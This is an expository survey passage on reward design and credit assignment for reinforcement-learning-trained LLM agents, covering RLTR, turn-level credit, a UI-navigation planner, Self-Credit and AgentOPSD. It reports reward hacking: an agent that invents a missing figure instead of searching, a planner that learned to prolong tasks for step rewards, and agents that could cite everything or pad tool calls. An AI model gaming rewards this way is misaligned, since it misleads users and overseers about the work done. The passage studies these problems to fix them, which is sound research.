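Sometimes there is no correct answer to check against. Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, faced this problem with company data. Their method, RLTR, trains a planner that only calls tools, while a frozen model writes the final answer. A judge model reads the tool calls and decides whether any necessary call is missing. The reward is the average of several verdicts, minus penalties for repeated or invalid calls.

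In one example, a user asks for the temperature difference between Beijing and Shanghai. The agent looks up only Beijing and invents the figure for Shanghai. A judge that scores the final answer accepts it, but one that scores completeness detects the missing search. On 925 runs, completeness verdicts matched human labels 74.6% of the time, compared with 65.3% for final-answer verdicts.

An 8-billion-parameter planner trained with RLTR led to correct answers on 51.6% of 855 Chinese factual questions. A model trained to both plan and answer, with a reward for its final answer, scored 45.2%. Some of this gap existed before reinforcement learning, since the scores after imitation alone were 44.4% and 41.4%. Reinforcement learning then added 7.2 points with RLTR and 3.8 with the answer reward. RLTR's completeness score on ordinary company questions was also higher (82.7% against 69.6%), but this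 is weaker evidence because RLTR training directly maximised completeness.

RLTR changes what the judge scores but still gives each run a single verdict, so it does not show which call deserved the credit. The planner also made more calls as training went on. It may have searched more thoroughly, but it may also have made unnecessary calls, which a judge looking for missing ones is unlikely to penalize.

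Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025) divide the credit between turns in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*. Their agent can search Wikipedia once and then has to answer. The search turn earns 0.2 for a valid tool call and 0.5 if the results contain an accepted answer. The final answer earns up to 1.5 for correctness. Formatting also earns small rewards.

Adding these rewards together would give 0.7 points to a good search followed by a wrong answer, and the wrong answer would share the credit. Zeng and colleagues therefore calculate a separate advantage for each turn. Their agent always used the search tool successfully and gave exactly the right answer 50% of the time. Agents trained with one advantage per rollout failed to use the tool and scored 20% to 30%.

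A reward for finding the answer suits questions that need only one search. In the library example, the best first search returns the architect's name but not the birth year, so it would earn only 0.2. A search that returned a useless page would earn 0.7 if the page happened to contain the right year.

### When step rewards outweigh finishing the task

In *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation*, Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter planner to operate iPhone apps. A 3-billion-parameter grounding model turned the planner's instructions into actions at exact positions on the screen, and Gemini-3.5-Flash handled swipes. Both of these models stayed frozen during the reinforcement learning.

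In an early run with GRPO, a judge gave the planner 1 point for every step that made progress and 10 points for completing the task. Each attempt could last up to 30 steps, and there were no penalties. The possible totals included:

- completing the task in 8 approved steps, for $8 + 10 = 18$ points;
- taking 30 approved steps without completing it, for 30 points;
- completing it on the last of 30 approved steps, for $30 + 10 = 40$ points.

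A success with $n$ approved steps earns $n + 10$, so it beats the 30-step failure only if $n$ is greater than 20. This encourages the model to prolong the task with steps that look productive.

Group comparisons can then give a successful rollout a negative advantage. Suppose one of eight rollouts completes the task in 8 steps and earns a reward of 18, while the other seven each fail after 20 approved steps and earn 20. The mean is 19.75, so the success gets an advantage of $-1.75$ and each failure gets $+0.25$. Broadcasting these advantages to every decision would make each decision in the only successful rollout less likely.

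Duan and colleagues report that the planner learned to prolong its attempts. They give no benchmark scores for this run, so it is unknown how much this hurt performance.

The rewards add up because the planner loses none when it moves away from the goal. If the judge instead subtracted as much for moving away as it added for moving the same distance closer, the total would depend only on where the attempt started and ended, so going in circles would earn nothing.

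The researchers instead made each step reward worth half the previous one, so no number of approvals is worth more than $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$. Completing the task adds 2 points and running out of steps subtracts 0.75, and neither amount shrinks with the number of steps taken. At the first decision, success in 8 approved steps is therefore worth about 3.99, while 30 approved steps without success are worth about 1.25.

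The judge still has a great deal of influence. An approved step earns 1 point, and completing the task earns 2.75 points more than running out of steps. If later approvals are the same, an approved step has a higher expected reward than a rejected one even when it lowers the chance of success by up to 36 percentage points.

Besides changing the discounting, the new version added penalties and replaced GRPO with PPO. A separate comparison better isolates the effect of the step rewards because it used PPO both with and without them. The table shows success rates in percent, measured after 336 updates for the versions trained with reinforcement learning.

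| Training | UINavBench (real iPhone apps) | iOSWorld (synthetic iPhone apps) | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.7 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| PPO, terminal reward only | 21.6 | 7.5 | 19.8 |
| PPO, step and terminal rewards | 32.4 | 2.3 | 32.8 |
| GiGPPO, step and terminal rewards | 28.4 | 9.8 | 31.9 |

Step rewards helped substantially on two benchmarks, but on iOSWorld the planner trained with them completed only about 3 of 133 tasks, compared with about 10 for the terminal reward alone. Duan and colleagues attribute the weak iOSWorld results partly to unfamiliar apps, and describe later planners looking in the App Store for real apps with the same names. Unfamiliar apps could affect both kinds of training, so they do not clearly explain the gap.

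GiGPPO adapts the idea behind GiGPO to live phones, where exactly the same screen almost never appears twice. For each screen, it finds the most similar one from another attempt at the same task. It gives the critic the reward that followed that screen and a measure of how similar the two screens are, so the critic can learn how much to rely on the match.

### Redistributing credit with the model's own signals

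The last two methods keep the terminal reward and change only how much of it each turn receives. They multiply the rollout's advantage by a weight for each turn:

$$\hat A_t = w_t\,\hat A, \qquad w_t > 0.$$

The weights come partly from the model itself. Because they are positive, the outcome still determines whether the update makes a rollout's decisions more or less likely. Groups in which every rollout has the same outcome still provide no signal.

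*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained search agents that write a summary whenever their context becomes too long. The agent cites the earlier turns that contained important evidence, and these citations determine which turns can get extra credit. An agent could exploit this by citing everything, so the method checks the citations against other rollouts of the same task. It treats two searches as the same if they return mostly the same documents.

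- In a successful rollout, a cited turn normally gets extra credit. It gets even more if at least two successful rollouts cite a matching turn and no failed ones do.
- If both successful and failed rollouts cite a matching turn, the extra credit disappears.
- In a failed rollout, a cited turn gets a larger penalty if at least two failed rollouts cite a matching turn and no successful ones do.

Without these checks, the citations would bias the update. Suppose a search makes no difference, the agent always cites it, and the task succeeds half the time. The search's credit should average zero. But with an advantage of $+0.5$ for success and $-0.5$ for failure, and a weight of 1.5 applied only in successes, it averages $0.5 \times 0.75 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = +0.125$, so the agent would learn to make more such searches.

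The ablations fit this explanation. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, an 8-billion-parameter agent scored 40.6% with Self-Credit. Without the larger penalty for repeated failures, it searched excessively, often failed to commit to an answer, and scored 26.5%. Citing turns at random gave 32.5%, so the agent's choice of turns also mattered.

Plain GRPO scored 27.7%, and the best competing method scored 32.1%. With a 32-billion-parameter agent, Self-Credit scored 47.0% and the best competitor scored 41.4%. The test set has only 83 questions, so Self-Credit's leads over the best competitors are about seven and five questions, though Yin and colleagues averaged over three seeds. The checks also show only that a turn tends to occur in successful rollouts, not that it caused the success.

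AgentOPSD gets its weights from the model's probabilities. Li (2026), in *AgentOPSD*, compares how likely the model is to choose an action $a_t$ with and without a helpful skill description $c$ in its prompt:

$$e_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,c)}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

If the skill makes the action more likely, the method counts this as evidence that the rollout will succeed. It starts from the group's success rate and updates this belief after every turn. Suppose three of eight rollouts succeed, so the odds of success are 3 to 5. If the skill doubles the probability of the first action, the odds double to 6 to 5, and the belief rises from 0.375 to 0.545. The same evidence would raise a belief of 0.95 only to 0.974, so it matters less once success already looks likely. (The full method also gives less weight to older evidence.)

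Turns that raise the belief most get more credit in a successful rollout and a smaller penalty in a failed one. The method needs no extra rollouts or critic, and it needs the skill only during training.

On ALFWorld's household tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 89.1% of the time with AgentOPSD, 81.2% with GRPO and 88.4% with StepOPSD, which uses similar evidence but scores each step separately. The earlier version of *AgentOPSD* (2026) also reports gains over GRPO in two other environments. When Li used only the size of each change in belief and ignored whether it agreed with the outcome, success fell to 80.5%. Changing how quickly old evidence fades moved the success rate between 82.0% and 89.1% with no consistent trend, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

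The skill can bias the average update even when the outcome fixes the sign of the credit. Suppose an action makes no difference but the skill favours it, so its weight is 1.25 in successes and 0.75 in failures. If the task succeeds half the time, the action's average credit is again $+0.125$. AgentOPSD therefore partly teaches the model to imitate what it would do with the skill in its prompt, which is harmful if the skill is wrong.

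Neither method's experiments used a frozen executor. Both could in principle work with one behind an API, because they need only the trained model's own text and probabilities. But AgentOPSD would then score how well an instruction matches the skill, not how the executor responds to it. The belief in success would therefore rise after an instruction that the skill favoured, even if the executor misread it.
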